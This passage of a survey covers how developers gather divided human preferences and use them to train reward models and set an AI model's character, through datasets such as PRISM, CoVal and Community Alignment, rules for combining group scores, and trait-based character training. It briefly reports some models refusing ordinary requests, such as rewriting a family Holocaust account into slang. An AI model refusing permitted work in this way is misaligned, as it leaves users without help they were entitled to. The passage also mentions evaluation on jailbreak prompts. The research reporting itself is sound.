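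GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, applying one value at a time. The experiment therefore shows that a preference can go undetected when the candidates are similar, but it didn't test how well these methods would learn from human raters who disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves.

It also concerns values more than tone, though some of the varied replies do differ in manner. When a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o's four independent replies all began "Of course!", while its varied replies included one that welcomed the break and one that suggested spending five minutes on the task first. But all four varied replies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B cheerfully agreed to chat. A developer interested in character would do better to ask for replies that differ in warmth or candour but match in length and content. Otherwise, raters who dislike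 long replies could appear to dislike warm ones.

Varying the candidate replies doesn't solve the problems of pooling. Shirali and colleagues showed that the reply DPO ranks highest can change with the mix of replies in the comparisons, so a developer who adds more blunt candidates could also change which reply wins overall.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. In each comparison, a rater chose one of four replies. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the same replies for 2,582 of the prompts. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

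The median rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. PRISM may have too little data per person to reveal individual tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) notes that PRISM has roughly a tenth as much data per person as the paper's own sample of heavy contributors to Community Alignment.

Recruiting a representative group was difficult. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. All raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the project's auditors had to read the explanations. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

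The Community Alignment researchers ran a second round of recruitment to reach groups that the first had missed, including people with less education. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that reward models trained on the dataset's English portion predicted the least educated group's choices much less well when those choices weren't in the training data. Nearly all of that group came from the second round. The drop could therefore reflect these raters' tastes or how the researchers recruited them, and a developer who attributed it to education could be wrong.

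### Trait-by-trait questions

Asking raters about particular traits can show whether they disagree about what a reply is like or about what they want in a reply. Suppose 38 of 100 raters choose the blunt reply, and the developer also asks everyone which reply was warmer. Thirty of the 38 say the one they rejected was warmer, so they saw the same warmth as the majority but didn't want it. The other eight say the blunt reply was warmer, so they disagree with the majority about which reply is warm.

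PRISM's questions came close to this. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening reply had done on qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, and then how important each quality had been to their choice. The first rating concerns what participants perceived in the reply and the second what they valued, but the two were strongly correlated for every quality except safety. Both correlated only weakly with what participants had said they valued in the initial survey.

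Raters answered both questions after choosing, and only about the reply they liked best. They may have chosen replies for the qualities they noticed most, or they may have been justifying their choice. PRISM's list also had no item for warmth or directness. In the pilot study by Petrova and colleagues, ratings of 30 qualities were strongly correlated. Trait questions are likely to add more information if raters answer them for both replies before picking a winner, or if separate groups answer the two kinds of question.

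Written reasons can reveal considerations that a fixed list leaves out. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of arguments in political tweets, people sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. Raters who appear to agree about a warm AI reply could likewise have different reasons, with some liking its sympathy and others its advice.

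### CoVal

To build OpenAI's *CoVal* dataset, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked people directly what a good reply should do. They recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each up to 20 value-sensitive prompts, which OpenAI had written for a study of public input into its rules. Participants ranked four replies to each prompt, then rated six suggested criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria.

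After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps every criterion, including those that conflict. The pruned version usually keeps four per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings and compatibility with one another.

One prompt came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted a legal way to avoid hiring them. The full version includes a criterion asking for a clear moral objection and another asking for a neutral tone that doesn't scold, both with positive average ratings. The pruned version has neither, so it no longer shows the disagreement over the model's manner. It tells the model to warn about legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business case for women leaders and not encourage men-only advertising.

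Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that pruning often favours dominant views. Suppose 60% of participants rate "be blunt" at −8 and 40% rate it at 6. The average is

0.6 × (−8) + 0.4 × 6 = −2.4

The researchers' method first rewrites negative criteria as positive ones, so this becomes "don't be blunt", with a rating of 2.4, which is the opposite of what the minority asked for. If everyone rates a blander criterion 3, it ranks higher and may displace any mention of bluntness.

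The full version preserves more, but its scoring formula also averages the ratings, so a criterion that half the participants rate 10 and the other half rate −10 counts the same as one that nobody cares about. To study the split, a developer has to look at the individual ratings.

### Predicting a person and predicting a crowd

The researchers tested CoVal on new replies to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. When CoVal scored one reply above another, an individual agreed a little over 60% of the time. But CoVal put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd's average ranking.

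The gap arises because individuals often depart from the crowd. Let c be the chance that a person orders two replies as the crowd does. If CoVal matches the crowd on 75% of pairs, and people depart from the crowd equally often on the pairs it gets right and wrong, then

share of individual choices predicted = 0.75 × c + 0.25 × (1 − c)

For this to equal 60%, c must be 0.7. Even a perfect prediction of the crowd's ranking would then get 30% of individual choices wrong. The true value of c may be somewhat lower, since CoVal probably does best on pairs where opinion is one-sided.

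These departures could be lasting differences in taste or momentary errors. The study can't show which, because the 685 original participants who returned ranked a new set of replies. A developer who wants one model for everyone might be satisfied with 75%, but one who wants to adapt to each user would need to know how much of the remaining disagreement is lasting.

The 75% also depends on which replies people compared. For the original replies, CoVal matched the crowd on only about 60% of pairs, even though the same people had supplied the criteria. In the later test, one of the three replies was a rewrite designed to meet the criteria, so it would score well on them. If people liked that rewrite for other reasons, such as extra detail, CoVal would look more accurate than it is.

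The pruned version did as well as the full one in both tests. This doesn't show that pruning is harmless to minorities, because the crowd's ranking is an average and the individual figure combines everyone's choices.

### Costs

With a fixed budget, using more raters for each prompt means collecting ratings on fewer prompts. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so paying 1,500 of them would have cost about £16,000. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

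Researchers disagree about whether to spend a rating budget on more items or on more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more stable with one rating for each document than with two ratings for half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make comparisons between two models more reproducible.

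The best balance depends on what the developer wants to measure. Pandita and colleagues simulated comparisons between two models using existing ratings of toxic comments. When the aim was to match the majority verdict, one rating per comment was most efficient. For three measures that compare the whole spread of ratings, 10 to 40 ratings per comment worked best. A developer interested in disagreement therefore has more reason to pay for extra raters than one who only wants to know which model is better on average.

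Recording who gave each rating also shows that the data contains less independent evidence than it seems to. In the toxicity data, the same people rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation included this, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in matching the majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500.

A developer could save money by assigning extra raters only to prompts that are likely to divide people, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests. However, the study's models often underestimated disagreement on items where raters took opposing sides, so a developer using this method should also assign extra raters to a random sample of prompts.

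Asking the same raters to do more also has limits. The people labelling political tweets reported that their work got worse after about two hours. *Who and What?* (2026) warns that requiring many ratings per item could exclude research groups with little funding, and recommends making fuller use of existing datasets.

### Rater privacy

Detailed information about raters makes their disagreement easier to study, but it also makes them easier to identify. PRISM links 77 pieces of information about each participant to everything that person wrote, and Community Alignment links 28. PRISM's creators replaced names with IDs, checked for personal details and prohibited users of the data from identifying anyone, but they acknowledge that risks remain, especially because the conversations deal with sensitive subjects. Community Alignment's instructions told raters not to include names, addresses or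 other identifying details.

These precautions may not protect people in small groups. Community Alignment has 531 raters from Italy, of whom about 9% are over 55 and 12% are foreign nationals. If age and nationality are unrelated, only about six people are in both groups. Adding gender, education and political views could single out one of them, and that person's comments on family or religion would then be easy to find. Publishing broader categories would reduce the risk but would also make it harder to tell whether small groups want something different from a model.

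## Reward models that represent different raters

A standard reward model gives each reply one score for everyone, so it doesn't use a record of who gave each rating. Researchers have built several alternatives. Those with the lightest data requirements use only anonymous choices to estimate how much people differ over a reply. Others sort raters into types or model each rater separately, and need several choices from each person. If all users are to get the same model, the developer must also decide how to combine the scores.

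### A range of scores for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of scores. In the simpler of their two versions, the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the reward model outputs its mean m and variance v. Then

P(A chosen over B) = F((m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

where F(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Training minimises −log of the probability that the formula gives to each recorded choice. The inputs are the same prompts, replies and choices that a standard reward model uses.

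With only two replies, the choices can't determine the variances. If a warm reply beats a blunt one 62% of the time, a gap of 0.31 between the means fits when the two variances add up to 1, and a gap of 0.61 fits when they add up to 4. Adding a third reply helps. Suppose a plain reply and an effusive one each beat the other half the time, but the plain one beats a poor reply 98% of the time and the effusive one beats it only 84% of the time. Single scores can't explain this, because the plain and effusive replies would need equal scores and should then beat the poor one equally often. The new formula can explain it with means of 0 for the plain and effusive replies and −2 for the poor one, and variances of 0.5 for the plain and poor replies and 3.5 for the effusive one.

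The other version replaces the bell curve with a list of possible scores and a probability for each, so it can also represent raters who split into two camps.

Both versions give a measure of how much people's choices depend on something the reward model can't see:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

A value of 1 means that the replies account for all the variation in scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined value showed that the method could detect the conflict without any record of which instructions a rater had followed.

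A developer can also score replies cautiously, using the bottom 1% of the distribution instead of the mean. With the list version, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful reply scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, and left accuracy on ordinary prompts at 66.2%. The standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, so the list version improved on it only when scored cautiously.

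Cautious scoring is easier to defend for safety than for manner, because it penalises any reply that divides people. If a reply's score is the 1st percentile of its reward distribution, then on a bell curve that score is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. A blunt reply with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, and a bland one with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2 scores −0.27. The bland reply ranks higher, although people like the blunt one more on average.

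The variance also combines raters' lasting tastes with their momentary errors, because the two can't be told apart when choices are anonymous. The formula draws the two scores independently, as if different people had judged the two replies. If two effusive replies differ only by a typo, everyone might prefer the one without it. But if both have a variance of 3.5 and their means differ by 0.5, the formula predicts that the better reply wins only 57% of the time.

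### Margins and calibrated judges

A developer can instead keep one score per reply and make the gap between two scores depend on how far people agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, do this with a margin. If k out of n judges prefer reply A,

margin = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − margin)

The margin is 1 when ten judges agree, 0.4 when they split seven to three, and 0 when they split evenly. With a larger margin, the chosen reply must lead by more to reach the same loss. This widens the gap more for clear preferences than for close ones. With unlimited labels, a pair that splits people 62 to 38 would end up with a gap of 0.55 instead of 0.49, and one that splits them 90 to 10 would end up with 2.91 instead of 2.20.

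Few datasets have many labels per pair, so Padmakumar and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B for ten judgements on each training pair. For 150 test pairs, they had three people estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each reply. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the 25 pairs from PRISM it rose from 0.47 to 0.66, but with so few pairs the gain could be chance, and on two of the other five sources the correlation fell. The test also compares the predictions with people's guesses about public opinion rather than with measured preferences. The researchers add that the method still follows the majority and doesn't settle how to treat a minority fairly.

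Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state what share of people would prefer reply B. When several labels per pair were available, the judge learned to write out their average. When there was only one, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the share that the judge states and y is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. This reward makes the true share the best answer. If 62% of people prefer B, a judge that states 62% earns 0.764 on average, one that states 50% earns 0.750, and one that states 100% earns 0.620.

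Li and colleagues gave each method 50,000 labels and found that reinforcement learning on 50,000 prompts with one label each beat training on 5,000 prompts with ten labels each, so variety in the prompts mattered more than precision about each one. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the judge, the average squared error was 0.076, so its predicted shares were typically off by about 28 percentage points. Part of that error is noise in the targets, because ten labels give only a rough estimate of a share. Rescaling an untrained judge's probabilities, which takes much less computation, got to 29 points. Training improved consistency more clearly. The trained judge gave the same verdict 89% of the time when the two replies swapped places, compared with 73% to 81% for untrained methods.

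The labels came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, so the judges learned to predict simulated disagreement. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on about 1,000 pairs, each rated by three human experts, but only compared them with the majority's verdict. The judge trained with reinforcement learning matched that verdict 73% of the time, against 66% for GPT-4. We still don't know whether such a judge can distinguish a pair that splits real people 50 to 50 from one that splits them 80 to 20. Even a perfect judge of this kind would show only how large the minority is, not who belongs to it.

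### Types of rater

If a developer knows which choices came from the same person, a mixture model can sort raters into types, each with its own reward model. The usual training method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a rough guess and repeats two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each type's reward model on everyone's choices, weighting each rater by that probability, and update the share of raters in each type.

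Consider again the population in which 60% of raters pick the warm reply with probability 0.9 and 40% pick it with probability 0.2. For a rater who picks the warm reply in four of five comparisons, step 1 gives

P(likes warmth) = (0.6 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8) = 0.987

A rater who picks the warm reply three times gets a probability of 0.68, and one who picks it once gets 0.002. Suppose the dataset contains only these three people. Step 2 then sets the share who like warmth to the average of their probabilities, 56%. That type's rate of choosing warmth becomes the weighted share of warm choices, 72%, and the other type's rate becomes 30%. Step 1 then repeats with these figures. With real replies, the reward models supply a different probability for each comparison, but the procedure is the same.

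*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version that assigns each rater to the single type that best explains their choices. The rater with three warm choices would then count fully as someone who likes warmth, even though there is a nearly one in three chance that this is wrong.

Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on pooled data from two groups of raters, varied the ratio of the groups, and tested how often the model predicted each group's choices. With equal groups, it was right for 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it was right for 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than random guessing. When they instead trained two reward models on mixed groups of 60 raters, the procedure had sorted every rater correctly after four rounds.

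That result came from simulated raters, which made the task easier. GPT-4 played every rater, each time following one of two written sets of preferences, and the procedure was set to look for two types. Real raters may differ by degree, with no gap between those who like warmth and those who don't, and nobody knows in advance how many types to look for.

### Individual raters

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) model each rater separately. Their data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. Their model combines a language model, which processes the comment, with a recommender system like those streaming services use to suggest films. From the comment and the rater's identity and demographic groups, it predicts the rating that person would give.

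On comments left out of its training data, the individual model's predictions were off by 0.61 points on average. A version given only each rater's groups was off by 0.81, and a pooled model by 0.90. Individual information therefore helped more than group information. It also made the errors more even across racial groups. The pooled model was off by 1.12 points for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the individual model was off by 0.65 and 0.62.

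These gains may not carry over to choices between AI replies. Some people rate everything as more toxic than others do, and a model can reduce its error a lot by learning each rater's general harshness. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which one fixed adjustment per rater made predictions far more accurate. But harshness cancels out when a rater compares two replies. The model also needs past ratings from everyone it represents, so it can't make individual predictions for a new user.

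Variational preference learning is designed for new users. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder, a network that reads a few of a rater's past comparisons and turns them into a short list of numbers, z. The reward model takes z as an extra input:

P(this rater chooses A over B) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

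The encoder outputs a range of values for z instead of one because a few comparisons reveal little about a rater. Training raises the probability of the recorded choices, with a penalty that keeps each rater's range close to a common starting distribution. For a new user, the developer runs the encoder on two to eight answers without retraining anything.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of a reward model's scores. The model may score replies from 0 to 1 for one rater and from 0 to 100 for another, and training a language model on both would mostly serve the second rater. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the rater would choose that reply over others in the data. For a single rater, this is the reply's Borda count. It always lies between 0 and 1, which puts all raters on the same scale but assumes that they all care equally.

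With two types of simulated rater, one preferring helpful replies and the other honest ones, the method correctly predicted 75% of choices and a pooled model 50%. With four types, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all the simulated raters agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than guessing.

### Shared features with personal weights

Low-rank models make a stronger assumption, which is that tastes differ only in how much weight people put on a few shared features:

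score for rater i = w_i1 × f_1(reply) + w_i2 × f_2(reply) + …

Each f is a feature that the model learns from the data, and each w is one rater's weight for it. Suppose a warm reply scores 2 for sympathy and 0 for directness, and a blunt reply scores 0 and 2. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives them scores of 1.6 and 0.4 and picks the warm one 77% of the time. A rater with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives them 0.6 and 1.4 and picks the warm one 31% of the time. Once the features are fixed, a developer can estimate a new rater's weights from a few choices, because there are only a handful of weights.

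In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) start from an existing reward model and replace its single-score final layer with one that outputs several scores. They train the features and the raters' weights together, using the same loss as the Bradley-Terry model. For new raters, they freeze the features and fit only the weights. They tested the method on real people's choices, using PRISM and a dataset in which workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each method predicted the choices of raters who weren't in the training data. PAL, an earlier method, represents each rater by an ideal reply and scores other replies by their distance from it.

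| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 comparisons per training rater | Reddit, 150 comparisons per training rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.2% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

Variational preference learning beat pooling by 25 points with simulated raters but did worse than pooling with new PRISM raters. Performance with simulated raters is evidently a poor predictor of performance with real people.

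LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is surprisingly large, given that each new rater supplied only about four comparisons. In the Reddit results, new raters supplied 50 comparisons each, yet LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 as the training data grew, because the pooled model improved faster. PRISM's pooled model trained on only about 2,500 comparisons, so part of LoRe's lead there may also reflect a shortage of training data. Giving each new rater somebody else's weights would help test this, since any gain that remained couldn't come from that rater's own tastes. In the later PRISM-X experiment, participants only slightly preferred a model adapted to their own ratings, which also suggests a smaller benefit in conversation.

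Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same formula in a method called PReF. They arrange the training data in a grid, with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of replies, and find its main patterns with a standard technique from linear algebra. These patterns are the first guess at the features and weights, which training then refines. For a new user, PReF chooses each question to reduce uncertainty about the user's weights as much as possible. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

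Some of the learned features resembled character traits. GPT-4 read the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies for each feature and gave the features labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The resemblance is partly by design, since the training data came from simulated raters with seven built-in traits. The grid requires many raters to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants almost never did, so the researchers used AI-generated labels for PRISM too.

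A test of PReF used 28 volunteers, who each compared two replies to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 answers set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a plausible range of 57% to 77%. This is encouraging evidence from real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of personal taste, because a change that nearly everyone likes would also beat the original.

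Both low-rank methods make a single best estimate of each person's weights separately. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises this approach because it ignores what similar raters have chosen and doesn't show how reliable the weights are. Many different sets of weights can fit the same four comparisons, so a developer who treats one set as certain may adapt a model to noise.

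### From several scores to one target

A developer who trains one model for everyone has to turn the different scores into a single target. The table shows invented scores for three replies, given by two groups of raters. One group likes warmth and includes 60% of the raters, and the other likes bluntness. The last three columns each apply a different rule for combining the scores. For the jury, the developer has given three of the twelve seats to the group that likes warmth and nine to the group that likes bluntness, perhaps because most of the model's intended users are like the second group.

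| Reply | Likes warmth (60%) | Likes bluntness (40%) | Average | Worst-off group | Jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 | 2 | **6.2** | 2 | 3.75 |
| Measured | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6** | 6.00 |
| Blunt | 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 1 | **6.25** |

Each rule picks a different reply. The average weights each group by its share of the raters, so the result depends on who signed up. If the group that likes warmth made up 57% of raters instead of 60%, the measured reply would have the highest average. *MPO* (2025) describes a general form of the averaging rule, in which the developer sets each reward model's weight.

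Chakraborty and colleagues use the worst-off rule. At each stage of training, their method finds the group with the lowest expected score and adjusts the language model to raise it. The rule applies across all the model's replies rather than to each one separately, so the model may vary its replies. With the scores in the table, a model that was warm half the time and blunt the other half would average 5 from each group, which is still worse than a measured tone every time.

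In the tests, GPT-4 used each group's preferences to compare the trained models' replies with the original model's. For one pair of groups, the model trained with the worst-off rule won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60% for the other. A model trained with a single reward model, on data with a ten-to-one majority, won 55% for the majority and 45% for the minority. The minority therefore gained without the majority losing, but the tests used only 50 prompts, so small differences mean little.

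The worst-off rule has a technical weakness. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores can change which reply the rule picks, even though the group's predicted choices in the Bradley-Terry model stay the same. If the scores of the group that likes bluntness were 7, 11 and 13 instead of 2, 6 and 8, the lowest scores would be 7 for the warm reply, 6 for the measured one and 1 for the blunt one, so the rule would pick the warm reply. The average and the jury would pick the same replies as before. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group therefore has to choose a common zero, such as each group's average score for the original model's replies. All three rules also need a common scale, because multiplying one group's scores by ten would let that group dominate the average and the jury.

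The jury rule comes from Gordon and colleagues. The developer specifies the seats, for example six women and six men, and the software fills them at random with matching raters from the data. It predicts each juror's rating and takes the mean. It then repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median, so that a few badly predicted jurors can't decide the outcome. When 16 online moderators designed their own juries to judge whether comments were toxic, the juries' decisions differed from a pooled model's 13.6% of the time on average. The comments whose verdict changed were more divisive, with two raters disagreeing about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others.

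Mathematically, a jury is a weighted average whose weights someone chose deliberately. This makes the choice visible, though it may still be unfair. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out the people most affected, or use the jury to avoid blame for a decision. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try different compositions.

A developer who doesn't want to favour any group can at least rule out replies that are worse for everyone. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) aims for models that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the table, this would exclude a reply that scored 5 with both groups, since the measured reply scores higher with both. It wouldn't help the developer choose among the warm, measured and blunt replies, because switching from any one of them to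 another would make one group worse off.

### Stereotypes, sparse data and missing types

One objection to representing different raters is that demographic labels can stereotype people. If a jury has a seat for a conservative woman, the software might treat all conservative women as having the same opinion. Gordon and colleagues reply that each seat goes to an actual rater with a record of individual judgements, and that their interface shows how much that person's rating differs from others in the same group. The drop in error from 0.81 to 0.61 supports this reply, because it means that people differ from their groups in predictable ways. The reply is weaker for rare combinations of traits. The test set included only 54 Hispanic conservative men, and a model with little data about a person relies on the opinions of similar people.

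Assigning seats by demographic group may be a poor way to represent disagreement about a chatbot's manner. Demographics explained little of people's choices in Prolific's data, so replacing six men with six women might barely change which reply wins. Mixture, variational and low-rank models avoid this problem by using only people's choices. But their types and features have no names, so outsiders can't see as easily whom a model favours.

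Another objection is that most raters supply too few comparisons. In the population described earlier, five comparisons per rater are enough, because assigning each rater to the likelier type would misclassify only about 3% of them. But those two types are unusually distinct. If half of raters picked the warm reply 60% of the time and the other half picked it 40% of the time, 32% of raters would be misclassified with five comparisons each, and about 8% with 50.

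Low-rank models reduce the problem by estimating fewer numbers per person, and PReF reduces it further by choosing better questions. A developer can also track uncertainty, giving a new rater the average weights at first and moving away from them only as evidence builds up, so that a mistaken guess does little harm. None of these methods helps if the rater's choices were mostly noise.

The most direct evidence against rater types is Prolific's finding that sorting people into hidden types didn't improve its predictions. Supporters of mixture models can reply that the data was poorly suited to detecting types. Prolific had only about two choices per person, on topics the participants picked themselves. Two models usually differ in accuracy, length and layout as well as warmth, so two choices reveal little about a person's preference for any one of these qualities.

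This defence has limits, because if people fell into a few sharply different groups, as the simulated raters did, some improvement should have appeared even with two choices each. The Prolific result is evidence against large, distinct groups, but it is consistent with tastes that vary by degree, which low-rank models represent more naturally. The Reddit data is a fairer test of such tastes because it has dozens of comparisons from each person, and there the best personal model beat the better-trained pooled model by 2.4 points.

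## Setting a character by written description, public input or user choice

Reward models, whether pooled or personal, use the replies people choose to estimate what they want. A developer can instead write down the character it wants, ask the public how the model should behave, or let each user choose the model's manner.

### Training from a list of traits

Anthropic first used character training on Claude 3. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024), the process went roughly as follows.

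1. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear".
2. Claude wrote messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values or about Claude itself.
3. Claude read the traits and wrote several replies to each message in keeping with them.
4. Claude ranked its own replies by how well they fitted the traits.
5. Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train Claude.

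These rankings follow written traits rather than any rater's taste. Suppose one trait is "I am warm, but I don't praise people without a reason". For the woman who lost her job, Claude should then rank a reply that offers sympathy and answers her question above one that calls her courageous. Every comparison uses the same criterion, and a developer who dislikes the result can edit the trait instead of recruiting different raters.

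The character still depends on people's tastes, but only those of a few employees. Anthropic's researchers chose the traits and closely checked how each one changed Claude's behaviour. They also had to decide how Claude should treat users who disagree with one another. They decided against having Claude adopt each user's views, which they considered pandering, or always take a middle position, which is still a single political view. They also decided against having it claim to have no opinions, because training leaves a model with leanings anyway. They chose to make Claude open-minded and honest about its leanings. A user who wants a neutral tool might reasonably have chosen differently.

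### An open version

Anthropic didn't publish its full method. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released the first open implementation and used it to give three small models 11 different characters. These included a sarcastic one, a sycophantic one, a "loving" one that validates feelings and a "flourishing" one that tells hard truths for humanity's benefit.

Each character has a constitution of about ten first-person statements. In the first stage, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. DPO then always treats the larger model's reply as chosen and the small model's as rejected, so the data contains no disagreement.

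In the second stage, the small model writes about its new character, for example in a long Wikipedia-style biography, and holds conversations with a copy of itself. It then trains on 10,000 of these reflections and 2,000 conversations. Maiya and colleagues think this teaches the model details that the constitution leaves out.

To find out which traits a model favours, the researchers gave it two words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive". They told it to adopt one without saying which, and a judge model guessed the choice from the reply. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so one description gave three different models similar characters.

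The second stage also made the characters more persistent. In one test, the original model answered a question in its usual manner and the trained model had to continue. A classifier recognised the intended character with scores of 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 after the first stage alone.

All these judgements came from AI models. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the example replies and also judged which traits the trained models had chosen, so a reply may have counted as "loving" because it resembled GLM's own examples. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and say that human raters would strengthen the findings. Asking the models to describe themselves would be a poor substitute for human raters. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), only about 24% of the links between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour were statistically significant.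 Of those, 52% ran in the direction that human psychology predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance.

It is also hard to measure how much a model has learned from a description that it already partly fits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) adds arbitrary preferences to its constitutions, including one about cheese, because the model already partly followed the rules on honesty and harm. Most assistants are already fairly warm, so a developer who trains for warmth faces the same problem.

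### From traits to reasons

The wording of the description matters too. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing who the model is ("I am risk-averse") instead of giving it rules for particular situations. In a related change, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude in January 2026 with a constitution that explains the reasons behind them. Claude uses the document to generate training conversations, replies and rankings. Anthropic expects a model that understands the reasons to handle unforeseen situations better, but it keeps fixed rules for a few high-stakes matters.

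Explanations leave more to interpretation than rules do. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to speak frankly and from "a place of genuine care". Frankness and care are easy to combine unless the frank answer hurts. In that case, a reader who wants comfort and one who wants bluntness can each find support in Anthropic's description.

Anthropic sought feedback on Claude's constitution from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. OpenAI drafts its equivalent, the Model Spec, mostly in-house. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, and dozens have written parts of the text. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised by how often its staff agreed once they had written the trade-offs down precisely. That suggests some disagreements about character come from vague wording. But people who chose to work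 at the same company may agree more easily than its users would.

### How a judge reads the description

A person or model also has to apply the description. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three AI models judge whether 5,000 replies complied with the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems with 48% of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37% and OpenAI's o3 with 36%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the replies. At these rates, they would agree on about 52% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.42.

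The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different readings of the Spec rather than oversights. In one case, the model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen Z slang and emojis. Gemini accepted the refusal because the Spec allows polite pushback, while Claude objected because the Spec lets users transform their own text.

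The prompts were deliberately made difficult by forcing a choice between two values, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests. But even when judges all agree, their ratings can leave a model's manner undecided. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence from household items, some models refused and others suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges found all the replies compliant, although a user might well find one curt and another considerate.

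Judges also differ in strictness. In *SpecEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient of three AI judges and GPT-4.1 the strictest, across documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model trained on one judge's verdicts therefore picks up some of that judge's tendencies along with the written character.

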